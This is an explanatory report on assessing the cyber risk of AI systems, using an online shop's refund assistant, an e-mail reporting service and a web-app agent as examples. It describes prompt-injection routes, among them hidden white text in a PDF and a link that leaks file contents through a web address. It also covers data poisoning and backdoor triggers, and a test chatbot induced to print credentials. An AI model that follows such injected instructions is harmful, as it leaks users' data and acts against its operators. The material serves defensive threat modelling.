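# Assessing the cyber risk of an AI system before deployment

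## What a cyber risk assessment of an AI system examines

A cyber risk assessment of an AI system is a structured examination of who could attack or misuse the system, through which of its parts, how likely that is, and who would be harmed. Ideally, an organisation completes it before putting the system into use and revisits it whenever the system changes. An AI system includes a model and the data, software, tools, permissions and people around it. The model is a mathematical construct, fitted to data, that turns an input into an output such as a prediction or a piece of text. Most of the assessment method comes from the security of ordinary software, but some of it needs changing for AI systems.

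Suppose an online shop wants an AI assistant to handle customers' messages, some of which include photographs. A small image classifier checks whether a photograph shows damaged goods. A large language model, which the shop rents from an outside company, looks up the order in the customer database, fetches the relevant page of the refund policy and writes a reply. If the policy allows, it also instructs the payment company to refund up to €200. Engineers call the fetching step retrieval, which means finding documents at the time of a request and giving them to the model as context. They call the whole system an agent because it chooses and carries out actions through tools, often over many steps.

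An asset is anything an attacker might want to steal, alter or disable. The shop's assets include its customer records, its refund policy, its money, and the credential (a long secret key) that identifies the assistant to the payment company. Security engineers ask about the confidentiality, integrity and availability of each asset. Confidentiality means that only people entitled to see something can see it. The assistant breaches confidentiality if it gives one customer another's address. Integrity means that nobody can alter data or the system's behaviour without authority. An attacker violates integrity by rewriting the refund policy or by persuading the assistant to ignore that policy. Availability means that the system works when people need it. The shop loses availability if someone floods the system with junk requests in the week before Christmas.

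Risk combines the likelihood of an attack or failure over a stated period with its impact, the harm to the organisation or to other people. If the shop expects 40 fraudulent refunds a year at €200 each, its expected loss is €8,000 a year, which it may well accept. A leak of the whole customer database might have a 1% chance of happening each year and cost €2 million, an expected loss of €20,000 a year. The leak is the larger risk, and €20,000 still understates it because much of the harm falls on customers rather than the shop. Few assessors have good enough figures for this calculation, so many rate likelihood and impact on coarse scales and use a risk matrix to combine them.

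### Names for the attacks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that gives assessors a common vocabulary. The March 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), groups attackers' goals into breaches of availability, integrity and privacy (the field's usual word for confidentiality). For generative models, which produce content such as text and images, it adds misuse, meaning getting around the developer's built-in restrictions. A draft dated 9 November 2026, also titled *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026), continues the series as SP 2400-102, with comments due by 18 December. NIST (2026) announced it as a report focused on attacks on agents, with a new index of those attacks.

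The draft has "SI systems" where the 2025 edition had "AI systems". The change comes from The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September that directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* notes that the order leaves legal definitions unchanged for now, and Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026) reported that some agencies still write AI. Elsewhere, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, but a system does not need such abilities to count as SI in the new federal documents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines an SI agent system as, typically, at least one generative model plus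 software that gives it tools, which would include the shop's assistant.

### The parts of the system and the attacks on them

A system's attack surface is every point where an attacker can put something into it or get something out. The shop's assistant has such points in its model, data pipeline, software components, tools and permissions, and in the people who run it.

Attacks on the model itself often require only the ability to send it inputs. In evasion, the attacker alters an input so that the model misjudges it. For example, a shop's customer might change the pixels of a photograph too slightly for a human to notice, causing the classifier to report an intact kettle as broken. In model extraction, the attacker sends the model many queries and uses the answers to copy it or to recover details of its design. Other attacks use queries to learn about the training data. Membership inference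 reveals whether a particular record was in that data, often by exploiting models' tendency to be more confident about examples they have seen before (Smith and Ingram, 2025, *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*). Data reconstruction recovers the content of the records. If the shop had tuned its model on old complaints, a stranger might recover parts of them.

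The likelihood of an attack depends partly on how much the attacker must know about the system. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish white-box attacks, which assume full knowledge of the model and its training data, from black-box attacks, which assume little more than the ability to query the model. They regard black-box attacks as the most practical. White-box tests are still useful because they test the system against the worst case.

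The data pipeline is everything that feeds the model, from the examples it learned from to the policy pages it retrieves. Data poisoning means planting malicious material anywhere in that data. It can be used to create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears. Smith and Ingram reproduce a well-known demonstration in which a yellow square stuck on a stop sign made a poisoned model read the sign as a speed-limit sign. The model behaved normally without the square, which is why ordinary accuracy tests are poor at finding backdoors.

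The model depends on software components that the shop did not write. A compromised package is third-party code to which an attacker has added malicious instructions, and it runs with the same access as the program that uses it. Model files can do the same damage. According to Smith and Ingram, more than 100 malicious models were found in early 2024 on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models; they exploited a file format that lets code run as soon as a program loads the file. A year later, researchers were still finding models there that used the same weakness.

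Tools and permissions determine how far an attack can reach. Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. A customer can type it into the chat window. The injection is indirect when it arrives in material the model reads, such as an e-mail or a supplier's web page. The victim of an indirect injection is often the person using the system. If the shop's assistant had no tools, a successful injection would produce a strange reply. With the payment credential it produces a refund, and with unrestricted database access it may leak data. An attacker who steals the credential from a programmer's laptop can bypass the model and deal with the payment company directly.

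Finally, the assessment examines how staff use AI. The shop's staff approve refunds above €200, but an employee who has seen hundreds of sensible recommendations may stop reading them. ANSSI, the French national cybersecurity agency, warns in *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025), co-signed by agencies from 18 other countries, that a lack of training can lead staff to over-rely on automation and miss anomalous behaviour. It also warns of "shadow AI", the use of public chatbots without the IT department's approval. A shop employee who pastes a customer's file into one has leaked it, even with no attacker involved.

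### The steps of an assessment

Methods differ in detail and in vocabulary, but an assessor of the shop's assistant would go through something like the following sequence.

1. State the use. The intended purpose is the use for which the provider supplies the system, as stated in its documentation: here, answering questions about orders and paying small refunds. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside that purpose that one can expect from normal human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Some customer will ask whether a cleaning product is safe around a baby. ANSSI wants organisations to analyse how sensitive the use is as soon as they consider an AI system.
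2. List the assets, along with the connections between them. A thief who wants the customer records may come in through the photo upload.
3. Map the data flows, usually in a diagram, and mark each trust boundary, a place where data or commands pass between parts that the organisation trusts to different degrees. A customer's message crosses one on its way into the model. A refund instruction crosses another on its way out.
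4. Find the threats. Threat modelling is the work of deducing from a system's design who could attack it, where and how. A dishonest customer and a resentful employee start from different places and want different things.
5. Rate each threat by likelihood and impact, so that the worst get attention first.
6. Choose controls, that is, protective measures, technical or organisational. ANSSI recommends fitting the system's autonomy to the risk, with human approval where necessary. Vassilev and colleagues describe designing a system on the assumption that its model will produce malicious output if malicious people can reach it. For the shop this means that ordinary program code outside the model checks that the order exists, that the refund does not exceed the price, and that the money goes back to the card that paid.
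7. Test the system with its controls in place. Testers attack it and record the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal.
8. Decide who accepts the residual risk, the risk left after the controls have done their work. This has to be someone with the authority to refuse and hold up the launch.

The assessor repeats earlier steps when a test exposes a problem or the system changes. If the assistant pays a refund to a stranger's card during a test, the assessor revisits the ratings and the controls, and adding a new tool means redrawing the map. All the later steps depend on the first. Without the refund tool, even the most successful injection would only embarrass the shop. If the same assistant were used in a pharmacy, still without a refund tool, a wrong answer might be the most serious harm on the list.

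### Where AI differs from ordinary software, and where it does not

Generative models "combine the data and instruction channels", as Vassilev and colleagues put it. A language model receives a shop's instructions, its policy page and a customer's message as one stream of text, so anyone who can supply data can try to supply instructions, an attack called prompt injection. A program that stores messages in a database can prevent the equivalent attack by passing each message as a value, which the database never executes. Developers of language models can mark untrusted passages, train models to give some sources of instructions priority over others, and filter out suspicious text. Vassilev and colleagues judged that the defences available in March 2025 did not give full protection, and suggested that designers assume injection remains possible wherever a model reads untrusted material.

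Model behaviour is also statistical. The same request can draw different responses, and a small change of wording can turn a refusal into compliance, so a test produces a rate rather than the pass or fail of a conventional test. Even a low success rate can let an attacker through after enough attempts. If one injection attempt in a hundred succeeds and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends *n* messages gets through at least once with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63% for 100 messages and 95% for 300. Real attempts are not independent. An attacker who learns from each refusal will do better than this, and one who keeps resending a message that the model reliably ignores will do worse. Either way, the shop needs to know how many attempts an attacker can make, and a limit on messages per customer becomes a security control.

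Flaws in an AI model are also harder to repair than flaws in conventional software. A conventional flaw is usually in specific lines of code, which an engineer can rewrite. A model's behaviour depends on a very large number of parameters at once, and training it to resist one attack may leave close variants working. Vassilev and colleagues contrast machine learning with modern cryptography, which often rests on formal proofs of security under certain conditions. No comparable proofs exist for the machine-learning algorithms in wide use, and some theoretical results limit what common defences can achieve. In June 2026 NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and presented it as support for a security model of continuous monitoring and updating. A single pre-launch assessment becomes outdated faster for an AI system than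 for most software.

An assessment of an AI system still has to include ordinary security work. ANSSI's analysis starts from the premise that AI systems face the same cyber threats as any other information system, including attacks on the machines that host them. Smith and Ingram, both at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, argue that conventional attacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than the mathematical attacks that fill the academic literature. They assume that the attacker already has access to the system, and their comparison is mainly with attacks that compute tiny changes to an input. Prompt injection requires neither that computation nor a break-in, only a way to get text to the model. The assessment therefore has to cover both conventional attacks and prompt injection. An assessor who used only NIST's 2025 taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues,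 would miss some of the conventional attacks, because it leaves attacks on the underlying platform to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies.

### What the European standard requires

Many of these steps became formal requirements in *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223), which the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) adopted on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to endorse it or publish it as their own and to withdraw any conflicting standard. The standard covers systems with deep neural networks, including generative AI, and exempts academics who build systems purely for research. In its provisions, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation.

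The duties begin before the system is built. An organisation deciding whether to create an AI system must document the problem it wants to solve, the security risks that AI would bring, and its strategies for reducing them. An honest account of these might lead the shop to drop the project, because a web form with fixed rules could handle most refunds and customers could not persuade it to break those rules.

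If the project goes ahead, the organisation must analyse the threats and manage the risks, and repeat this whenever someone introduces or changes a setting. ETSI says threat modelling should also address attacks specific to AI, and its examples are data poisoning, membership inference and model inversion (deducing sensitive training data from a model's outputs). The examples do not include prompt injection, although the standard's introduction mentions the indirect kind. Prompt injection is probably the most likely attack on the shop's assistant, so an assessor who treated the examples as a complete list would miss it.

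An AI system must have only the permissions on other systems that its function requires, and the risk of each permission must be assessed. The shop's assistant should be able to read only the order of the customer it is talking to. Developers must also manage the risk of functions the system does not need. ETSI gives the example of a multimodal model, which handles several kinds of input such as text and images, in a system that uses only one of them. The shop sends photographs to a separate classifier, so its language model does not need to accept images, and switching that ability off removes one way to attack the system.

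ETSI requires organisations to re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use. It gives no reason, but a likely one is that the supplier tested the model without the shop's instructions, database or refund tool. As part of a security assessment, developers must test everything they release. System operators must also test before deployment, with the developers' support. ETSI recommends, but does not require, using independent testers and treating a major update as a new model that needs to be tested again.

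ETSI's scheme divides the work mainly between developers, who create or adapt a model or system, and system operators, who deploy or maintain one within their own infrastructure. Data custodians have a smaller role. They control data permissions and data integrity, and must make sure that the system's intended use suits the sensitivity of its training data.

| Matter | Developer | System operator |
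|---|---|---|
| Threats the developer cannot resolve | Must report them to the system operator | Must inform end-users; uses the report to model threats to its own system |
| Controls | Must manage the risks of superfluous functions | Must apply controls in line with its risk tolerance, taking cost into account |
| Testing | Must test before release; should share the findings | Must test before deployment |
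| Security updates | Must provide them where possible, and plan for cases where it cannot | Must deliver them to end-users |
| Records | Must keep an audit trail of models, datasets and prompts | Must log system and user actions |

One organisation can hold several roles. The company that trained the language model is a developer, and the shop is a system operator. The shop is also a developer because its programmers wrote the code that connects the model to the database and the payment company, and it therefore cannot leave the testing to its supplier. The duty to report unresolved threats matters most in arrangements like this one, where the supplier has never seen the refund tool and the shop cannot inspect the model's inner workings.

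ETSI acknowledges that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls. It does not set a limit on that risk, a maximum attack success rate or a scale for rating threats, and it does not specify who must accept the remaining risk. Operators judge controls against their own corporate risk tolerance. This works tolerably well for fraudulent refunds, where the shop loses its own money, but less well for the customer database, because the people whose addresses would leak have no say in how much risk the shop tolerates.

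## Finding threats in a small company's e-mail reporting service

Researchers have published several methods for finding threats to generative AI systems, but there is little evidence of how they perform in ordinary companies. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tests three of them on a real service supplied by a small company. The service reads customers' e-mails and any attached PDFs, and writes market reports tailored to each customer. It runs on Microsoft's Power Platform, which handles the workflow and customer data, and uses language models rented through Microsoft's Azure cloud.

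### The service as a diagram

Threat modelling usually starts with a data-flow diagram, which has four kinds of element. External entities are people or outside systems, such as the customers; processes are programs that work on data; data stores hold data; and data flows are arrows that show where data moves. The e-mail service has 2 external entities, 10 processes, 7 data stores and 27 data flows. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues analysed only four processes that involve generative AI (elsewhere they count three such components) and the flows in and out of them.

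| Process | Data coming in | Data going out |
|---|---|---|
| PDF processing | E-mail attachments | Processing status; attachment metadata |
| Validated e-mail processing | Validated e-mails | Processed e-mail data; processing status |
| Customer record pre-processing | Customer records | Pre-processed records |
| Customer report generation | Pre-processed records; authorisation data | Customer reports |

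Of the last two processes, one prepares the customer records and the other turns the result into a report. If text from an attachment ends up in the customer records, it could influence a report written weeks later. Following untrusted data through a system in this way is called taint tracing, and a rough diagram is enough to do it.

### STRIDE applied to one attachment

STRIDE, a Microsoft technique named after the initials of its six threat categories, is the best-known way to get from a diagram to a list of threats. *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015) describes the procedure. The analyst considers spoofing and repudiation for each external entity, all six categories for each process, and tampering, information disclosure and denial of service for each flow and store. The whole e-mail service has 2 × 2 + 10 × 6 + 27 × 3 +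 7 × 3 = 166 combinations. For each one, the analyst works through a tree of template threats and discards those that the stated assumptions rule out.

Suppose an analyst does this for a PDF on its way from a customer to the PDF processor.

| Category | Meaning | Example with the attachment |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone passes for another user or program | A competitor sends a PDF from an address that looks like the customer's |
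| Tampering | Someone alters data or software without authority | An intruder on the mail server changes the sales figures in the PDF |
| Repudiation | A user can deny having done something | The customer denies sending the PDF, and the company has no log to prove otherwise |
| Information disclosure | Someone obtains data they have no right to see | An outsider reads the PDF in transit |
| Denial of service | The system becomes unavailable to its users | Someone sends thousands of enormous PDFs and the processor stalls |
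| Elevation of privilege | Someone gains access that the system should refuse | A malformed PDF exploits a bug in the software that opens it and runs the attacker's code |

Suppose the PDF contains white text on a white page telling the model to report that a rival's sales have halved. The sender is a genuine customer, nobody has altered the file on the way, and it opens normally. *ADMIn* (Kumar, Mayo and Bahiss, 2024) classes prompt injection as elevation of privilege, so STRIDE has a category for the hidden text. But an analyst will put it there only if they already know about prompt injection, and a checklist written for ordinary software doesn't mention it.

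In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) gave Microsoft's standalone threat-modelling tool, which is based on STRIDE, a diagram of a practice banking application with 63 known security flaws. The threats it identified covered 35 of the flaws, including every one in session management, but none of the 10 in the bank's AI customer support.

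### Three methods made for AI

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues searched the literature in June 2025, found 337 candidate papers and narrowed them to eight. They picked three methods from these.

The first comes from Gülen, Tuna and colleagues at Ericsson (2024), in *Threat Modeling of AI-as-a-Service Framework*. The analyst sorts the system's assets into data, model, environment and process, then looks up a STRIDE-based list of threats and countermeasures for each group. The method was written for AI services offered over future 6G mobile networks, which may be why its lists have no entry for prompt injection.

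Kumar and colleagues' method, ADMIn (attacks on dataset, model and input), starts from attacks instead of assets. In its original form, the analyst takes a standard diagram of how developers build AI software, removes the steps that a project did not use, and attaches the relevant attacks to the rest. The list of attacks includes prompt injection, but Kumar and colleagues tried the method only on two image-recognition systems, one for identifying New Zealand's plants and animals and one for spotting potholes. Neither took text prompts, so those trials could not show how well the method finds prompt injection.

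*Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) describes ThreatFinderAI, which automates part of the search for threats. The user draws the system in a web-based editor with 72 symbols for AI assets such as training data and models. The software extracts the assets from the drawing and looks up matching threats in public catalogues. The user then decides which threats are relevant, looks up controls for them, and can estimate the losses that might remain.

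To compare the results, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues used a list of ten risks for language-model applications from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation. For each risk in the 2025 edition, the table shows where in the service they found it with each method.

| OWASP risk (2025) | AI-as-a-Service | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt injection | Not found | All four processes | All four processes |
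| 2. Sensitive information disclosure | All four processes | Three outgoing flows | All four processes and three outgoing flows |
| 3. Supply chain (flaws in third-party models, data or software) | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| 4. Data and model poisoning | All four processes and all incoming flows | All four processes and all incoming flows | All incoming flows and three outgoing flows |
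| 5. Improper output handling (passing on model output without checking it) | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| 6. Excessive agency | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| 7. System prompt leakage (exposure of the developer's instructions to the model) | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| 8. Vector and embedding weaknesses (flaws in the numerical index used for retrieval) | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
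| 9. Misinformation | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| 10. Unbounded consumption (use that exhausts capacity or runs up costs) | PDF processing and report generation | PDF processing and report generation | PDF processing and report generation |

Of the nine risks that applied, the AI-as-a-Service method found three and the other two methods found four each. Five of the nine were not found by any method.

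The difference between scores of three and four depends partly on how the researchers matched threats to risks. The AI-as-a-Service method has no separate entry for data poisoning, but they gave it credit because an analyst could treat poisoning as a form of tampering. It has an entry for evasion, which they describe as manipulating outside inputs to change the model's behaviour or bypass the intended processing. That is close to a description of prompt injection, but they gave the method no credit for that risk. They say they matched conservatively when a match was unclear. More generous matching could have given all three methods the same score.

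The five gaps are harder to explain away. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines excessive agency as the weakness that lets a model's unexpected or manipulated output lead to damaging actions. It usually comes from giving the model more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs. In OWASP's example, an assistant should only summarise a mailbox, but its plug-in can also send mail, so a malicious message can make it forward private information to a stranger. Such a problem is hard to notice in a data-flow diagram, because the arrow from the e-mail processor to a data store looks the same whether the processor is allowed only to add records or also to delete them.

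This diagram also doesn't show supply-chain risks, because it includes the PDF processor but not the libraries inside it. None of the three methods has symbols or threat lists for components such as third-party libraries, and a company that rents its models and builds on another firm's platform has many such components. An AI system can also produce misinformation without an attacker. For a business that sells market reports, an invented sales figure could do more damage than most of the attacks in the catalogues.

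OWASP replaced its list in August 2026, shortly after the study appeared. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), and supply-chain risk is fourth in the order given by SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. The gaps now look worse, because Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues could not find either of these risks with any of the methods.

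The new ranking has a better foundation than the old one because OWASP (2026) checked its experts' opinions against thousands of real incidents. The opinions did not always match the incidents. Prompt injection is still first, but it would not make the top ten on the number of incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that companies work hard to stop it, so fewer successful attacks reach the public databases. That is plausible, but the numbers could look the same if experts overrated the threat or victims rarely noticed it. An assessor can use the list to check for forgotten threats, but a risk's rank is weak evidence of how likely it is in a particular system.

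### The developers' opinions

Seven members of the company's development team rated the three methods on a six-point scale for seven aspects, including effectiveness and effort. ThreatFinderAI scored highest on all seven. Each method scored lowest for finding threats that involve both people's behaviour and technology. The developers found prompt injection, data poisoning and leaks of sensitive information the most valuable threats to identify, and one said the team would not have caught leaks through cloud services on its own. Before adopting any of the methods, they wanted templates, a short training session and a connection to the ticketing system they already use to track their work.

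These ratings are first impressions from developers who had read a report on the results but had not applied the methods, so their scores for effort are guesses. The report also included the comparison with OWASP's list, so they knew which methods had covered more before they rated them. In a trial by von der Assen and colleagues, seven people who had used ThreatFinderAI were less uniformly positive, giving it usability scores between 45 and 85 out of 100. The comparison of coverage comes from one system with an unusual job, and an online shop or a hospital might expose different gaps.

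### How many threats an analysis misses

Matching results to ten broad headings cannot show how many individual threats an analyst overlooked. A method gets credit for prompt injection whether it turns up one route for an attack or all of them. Scandariato and colleagues counted individual threats for ordinary STRIDE. In the first two years of their study, 41 master's students in ten teams analysed an online publishing system for newspapers. Two security experts then marked each team's work, counting true positives (correct threats, TP), false positives (incorrect threats, FP) and false negatives (overlooked threats, FN). From these come two measures:

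- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of reported threats that are correct;
- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of existing threats that the team reported.

The average team reported about 21 correct threats and 5 incorrect ones, and overlooked 39. Mean precision was 0.81 and mean recall 0.36, so most of the reported threats were correct, but teams missed about two thirds of those present. In the third year, another 16 students analysed a version with some security controls in place, and mean precision and recall fell slightly, to 0.76 and 0.31.

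The teams' results varied widely. One team found 53 threats and overlooked 2, while another found 8 and overlooked 52. Teams that spent longer did not reliably find more. The students also seemed unaware of how much they had missed, which matters because analysts stop looking when they think they have finished. Professionals might do better, although these students had more training in the technique than was then usual at Microsoft.

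Precision can also be low. In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022), mean precision was only 0.40 for groups that examined the diagram element by element and 0.43 for those that examined interactions between elements. One group reported 7 correct threats and 63 incorrect ones. Low precision means somebody has to spend time investigating false alarms, whereas low recall leaves real weaknesses in the system.

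A good catalogue seems to help users find the relevant threats. The platform that von der Assen and colleagues used for their trial handles clinical data, and four experts had already found 44 threats to it. ThreatFinderAI's catalogue contained all 44 among its 96 entries. Four of the seven users, including a pharmacist, picked out every relevant threat, although none of the seven reported any cybersecurity knowledge. However, von der Assen and colleagues used the experts' list to define which threats were relevant, and they acknowledge that they cannot prove it complete.

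Adamov and colleagues avoided that problem by using applications whose flaws were known in advance. They tested Microsoft's tool and their own, which uses a language model (GPT-5 in this test) and several catalogues to generate threats. Their tool covered 46 of the 63 flaws when given only the diagram of the practice bank. It covered 58, including all 10 in the AI customer support, when they added documentation and merged the results of two configurations. The comparison favoured their tool, because they ran Microsoft's only once. They also did not count irrelevant threats, so a tool that listed every possible threat would have scored 100%. Human review is still necessary. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) describes models that invented categories or gave explanations that contradicted the STRIDE category they had chosen.

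### STRIDE-AI and its sandbox test

Another approach is to keep STRIDE's six headings but change their meanings. *STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) redefines tampering as the poisoning of data or models, and elevation of privilege as bypassing a model's safety training. (Mauri and Damiani used the same name for a different method in 2021.) The new meanings prompt an analyst to think about attacks on AI, but some are narrower than the old ones. Information disclosure, for example, becomes model inversion, which concerns only training data. If the e-mail service put one customer's figures into another customer's report, that would be a serious disclosure but not model inversion.

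Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tested their method on a chatbot that answered questions about a fictional company's products and read customers' e-mails. The chatbot was built on Llama-3-8b, a small open model. They wrote 50 hostile prompts, ten for each of five types of attack, and ran each one three times. The attack success rate was 80%. They then stripped markup from retrieved documents and enclosed each e-mail in tags that marked it as untrusted content, and the rate fell to 15%.

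The result shows that two cheap controls stopped most of a fixed set of attacks on one small model. It is much weaker evidence that STRIDE-AI is a good way to find threats, because nobody analysed the same chatbot with plain STRIDE or with OWASP's list, and anyone using OWASP's list would have found prompt injection immediately. The figures are also approximate, since 15% of 150 runs would be 22.5 successes.

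The test also doesn't show what a determined attacker would achieve with many attempts and with prompts rewritten to get around the new defences. It is also unclear how much harm the successful attacks would have done. In the published example, the chatbot replies that it has made a customer an administrator and prints a table of user names and passwords. The description of the set-up mentions no tool for changing accounts and no user database, so the model may have made up the table. In a real assessment, the first thing to check would be whether the passwords were real, because that would make the attack a breach rather than an embarrassment.

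### What a threat catalogue can guarantee

An analyst who works through a catalogue properly will have considered every entry for every part of the diagram. This is especially useful for a small company with no security specialist. Without the catalogue, the developers of the e-mail service might have missed prompt injection.

STRIDE's catalogue of threats may be incomplete. Scandariato and colleagues measured a recall of 0.36, but only against the threats in STRIDE's own trees. They did not count a threat missing from the trees as overlooked, so the share of all real threats that the students found can only have been the same or lower.

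The outcome also depends on what analysts leave out. Von der Assen and colleagues describe a law firm that was considering a language model to draft objection letters. ThreatFinderAI suggested six threats to the confidentiality of customer information. The analysts removed the three that arise only when developing a model, then set aside one more because the firm already knew about it. They had decided earlier that errors in the letters were less critical, since an adviser would check each one by hand. These decisions are all defensible, but the one about errors assumes that the adviser will not come to over-rely on the model. Having taken accuracy off their list of concerns, the analysts will not find a catalogue entry that corrects this assumption.

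Because the list of threats will be incomplete, some controls should not depend on it. NIST's 2025 taxonomy says designers should assume some attacks will get past the model, and OWASP agrees, according to Infosecurity Magazine. In the e-mail service, the company could let the PDF processor write only attachment metadata. A hidden instruction could still falsify the metadata, but it could not delete a customer's records, even if nobody had anticipated the attack.

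## Scoring the risks of an AI web-app builder

After listing the threats they face, many companies score each one to decide which to deal with first. *Securing Agentic AI* works through this procedure for three kinds of agent. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) published this guidance on 17 June 2026 as an addendum to its 2024 guidelines on securing AI systems. In one example, a company buys "VibeCoder", a hosted agent (one that runs on the vendor's computers) that writes web applications, searches the internet and reads the company's files.

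The assessor maps the agent's workflow, sets its autonomy level, traces untrusted data through the map and lists scenarios in which something goes wrong. They then rate each scenario from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, and multiply the two ratings to get a score. Finally, they choose controls and rate each scenario again.

### The workflow and the autonomy level

A workflow map shows the order in which an agent does things, which a data-flow diagram usually leaves out. A simple map of VibeCoder might look like this:

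1. An employee describes the application they want.
2. The agent plans the work.
3. It searches the internet for documentation and sample code.
4. It reads company files, such as a price list.
5. It writes the code, runs it and corrects mistakes.
6. The employee publishes the finished application.

The agent may go back and forth between steps 3, 4 and 5. Its autonomy level describes how much freedom it has to do so. CSA credits the autonomy scale to NVIDIA's February 2025 post *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security*.

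| Level | Name | Who or what decides the next step | A web-app builder at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Inference API | Nothing to decide: one request leads to one model call | Returns a piece of code for a description |
| 1 | Deterministic system | The developer, who fixed the order of several model calls in advance | Always writes the page, then checks it, then summarises it |
| 2 | Weakly autonomous system | The model, but only at decision points that the developer fixed | Chooses whether to consult the documentation before a compulsory test |
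| 3 | Fully autonomous system | The model, which can call tools whenever it likes and revise its own plan | Searches, reads, writes and starts again as it sees fit |

VibeCoder is at level 3 if it decides for itself when to search and which files to open. The level determines how many routes through the system an assessor has to consider. A level 1 system has one route. A level 2 system with five yes-or-no decisions has at most 2⁵ = 32, which a person can check one by one. A level 3 agent that picks one of three tools at each of ten steps has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible sequences, and real jobs often take more than ten steps. The assessor therefore has to assume that anything a level 3 agent reads can influence anything it does afterwards.

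The level is not itself a measure of risk. A level 3 agent with no access to files or the internet may be less dangerous than a level 1 system that pays every invoice it receives.

### Tracing untrusted data

In taint tracing, the assessor marks each source as trusted or untrusted, then treats a step's output as tainted if any of its inputs is tainted. Suppose an employee asks VibeCoder for a page that shows delivery times.

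| Step | What the model has read so far | Tainted? |
|---|---|---|
| Read the request | The request | No |
| Read the delivery schedule | The request and a company file | No |
| Open a web page about calendar software | The request, the file and a stranger's page | Yes |
| Choose another company file to read | All of the above | Yes |
| Open a link | All of the above and the second file | Yes |

The last two steps are the dangerous ones because the agent uses its own legitimate access, but a stranger may have influenced which file it reads and which link it opens.

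If the agent saves notes or code during a tainted job, a later job that reads them is also tainted, even if it never accesses the internet. Company files can also be tainted from the start, because many came from outside as invoices, CVs or e-mails.

To remove taint, a check must be too narrow to let an instruction through. If ordinary code accepts only a date, or one option from a fixed list, the result is safe to pass on, although it may still be false. Asking a second language model to summarise the web page is not enough, because the summary may repeat the attacker's instruction or the second model may follow it.

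An outsider can steal data by this route only if the agent reads something the outsider wrote, has access to something confidential, and can send information out. VibeCoder can do all three. The company can block this route by removing any one of these abilities, for example by using separate sessions for internet research and for work with confidential files.

### From a scenario to a score

In one of CSA's scenarios, an injected link leaks data. For example, a web page could tell the agent to copy part of a company file into the end of a web address and then open that address. The attacker's server would record the address, including the copied text. CSA rates the impact at 4 and the likelihood at 3, for a score of 4 × 3 = 12. Controls reduce the likelihood to 2 but leave the impact at 4, so the score falls to 8.

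The table adds two hypothetical scenarios with ratings that an assessor might choose for the same product.

| Scenario | Before controls | Control | After controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| An injected link leaks data (CSA's ratings) | 4 × 3 = 12 | Controls that make a leak less likely | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| The finished application has a flaw that shows visitors other customers' records (hypothetical) | 4 × 4 = 16 | A security scan and a programmer's review before publication | 4 × 2 = 8 |
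| The agent overwrites important company files (hypothetical) | 4 × 2 = 8 | Daily backups | 2 × 2 = 4 |

Backups lower the impact rating of the third accident because they reduce the harm, but they don't make the accident less likely. The flawed application would be handled first because it has the highest initial score. An attacker would only have to find the mistake after publication, without needing to plant an instruction.

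CSA lowers the likelihood from 3 to 2 without any measurement to support the change. A company could get some evidence by attacking the agent repeatedly with and without the control, which is how developers of browser agents measure attack success rates. Even if 100 independent attempts all failed, the true success rate could still be about 3%, since a rate of 3% produces 100 failures in a row about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The likelihood also depends on how often the agent will encounter attacks, which the company cannot measure by testing the agent.

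### What the buyer cannot see

The company that buys VibeCoder can inspect very little of it. The company can see what the agent produces and which permissions it requests, but probably can't see the instructions the vendor gives the model, how the vendor filters web pages, or whether one customer's data is properly separated from another's.

This affects nearly every step of the assessment. The buyer's map shows the vendor's system as one large box. If web pages and company files both go into the box, the buyer has to assume they mix there, even if the vendor keeps them separate. The buyer may base the autonomy level on the vendor's marketing, and an update could raise that level from 2 to 3 without any visible change. A likelihood rating of 2 may depend on a filter that the buyer has never tested and the vendor could remove next month.

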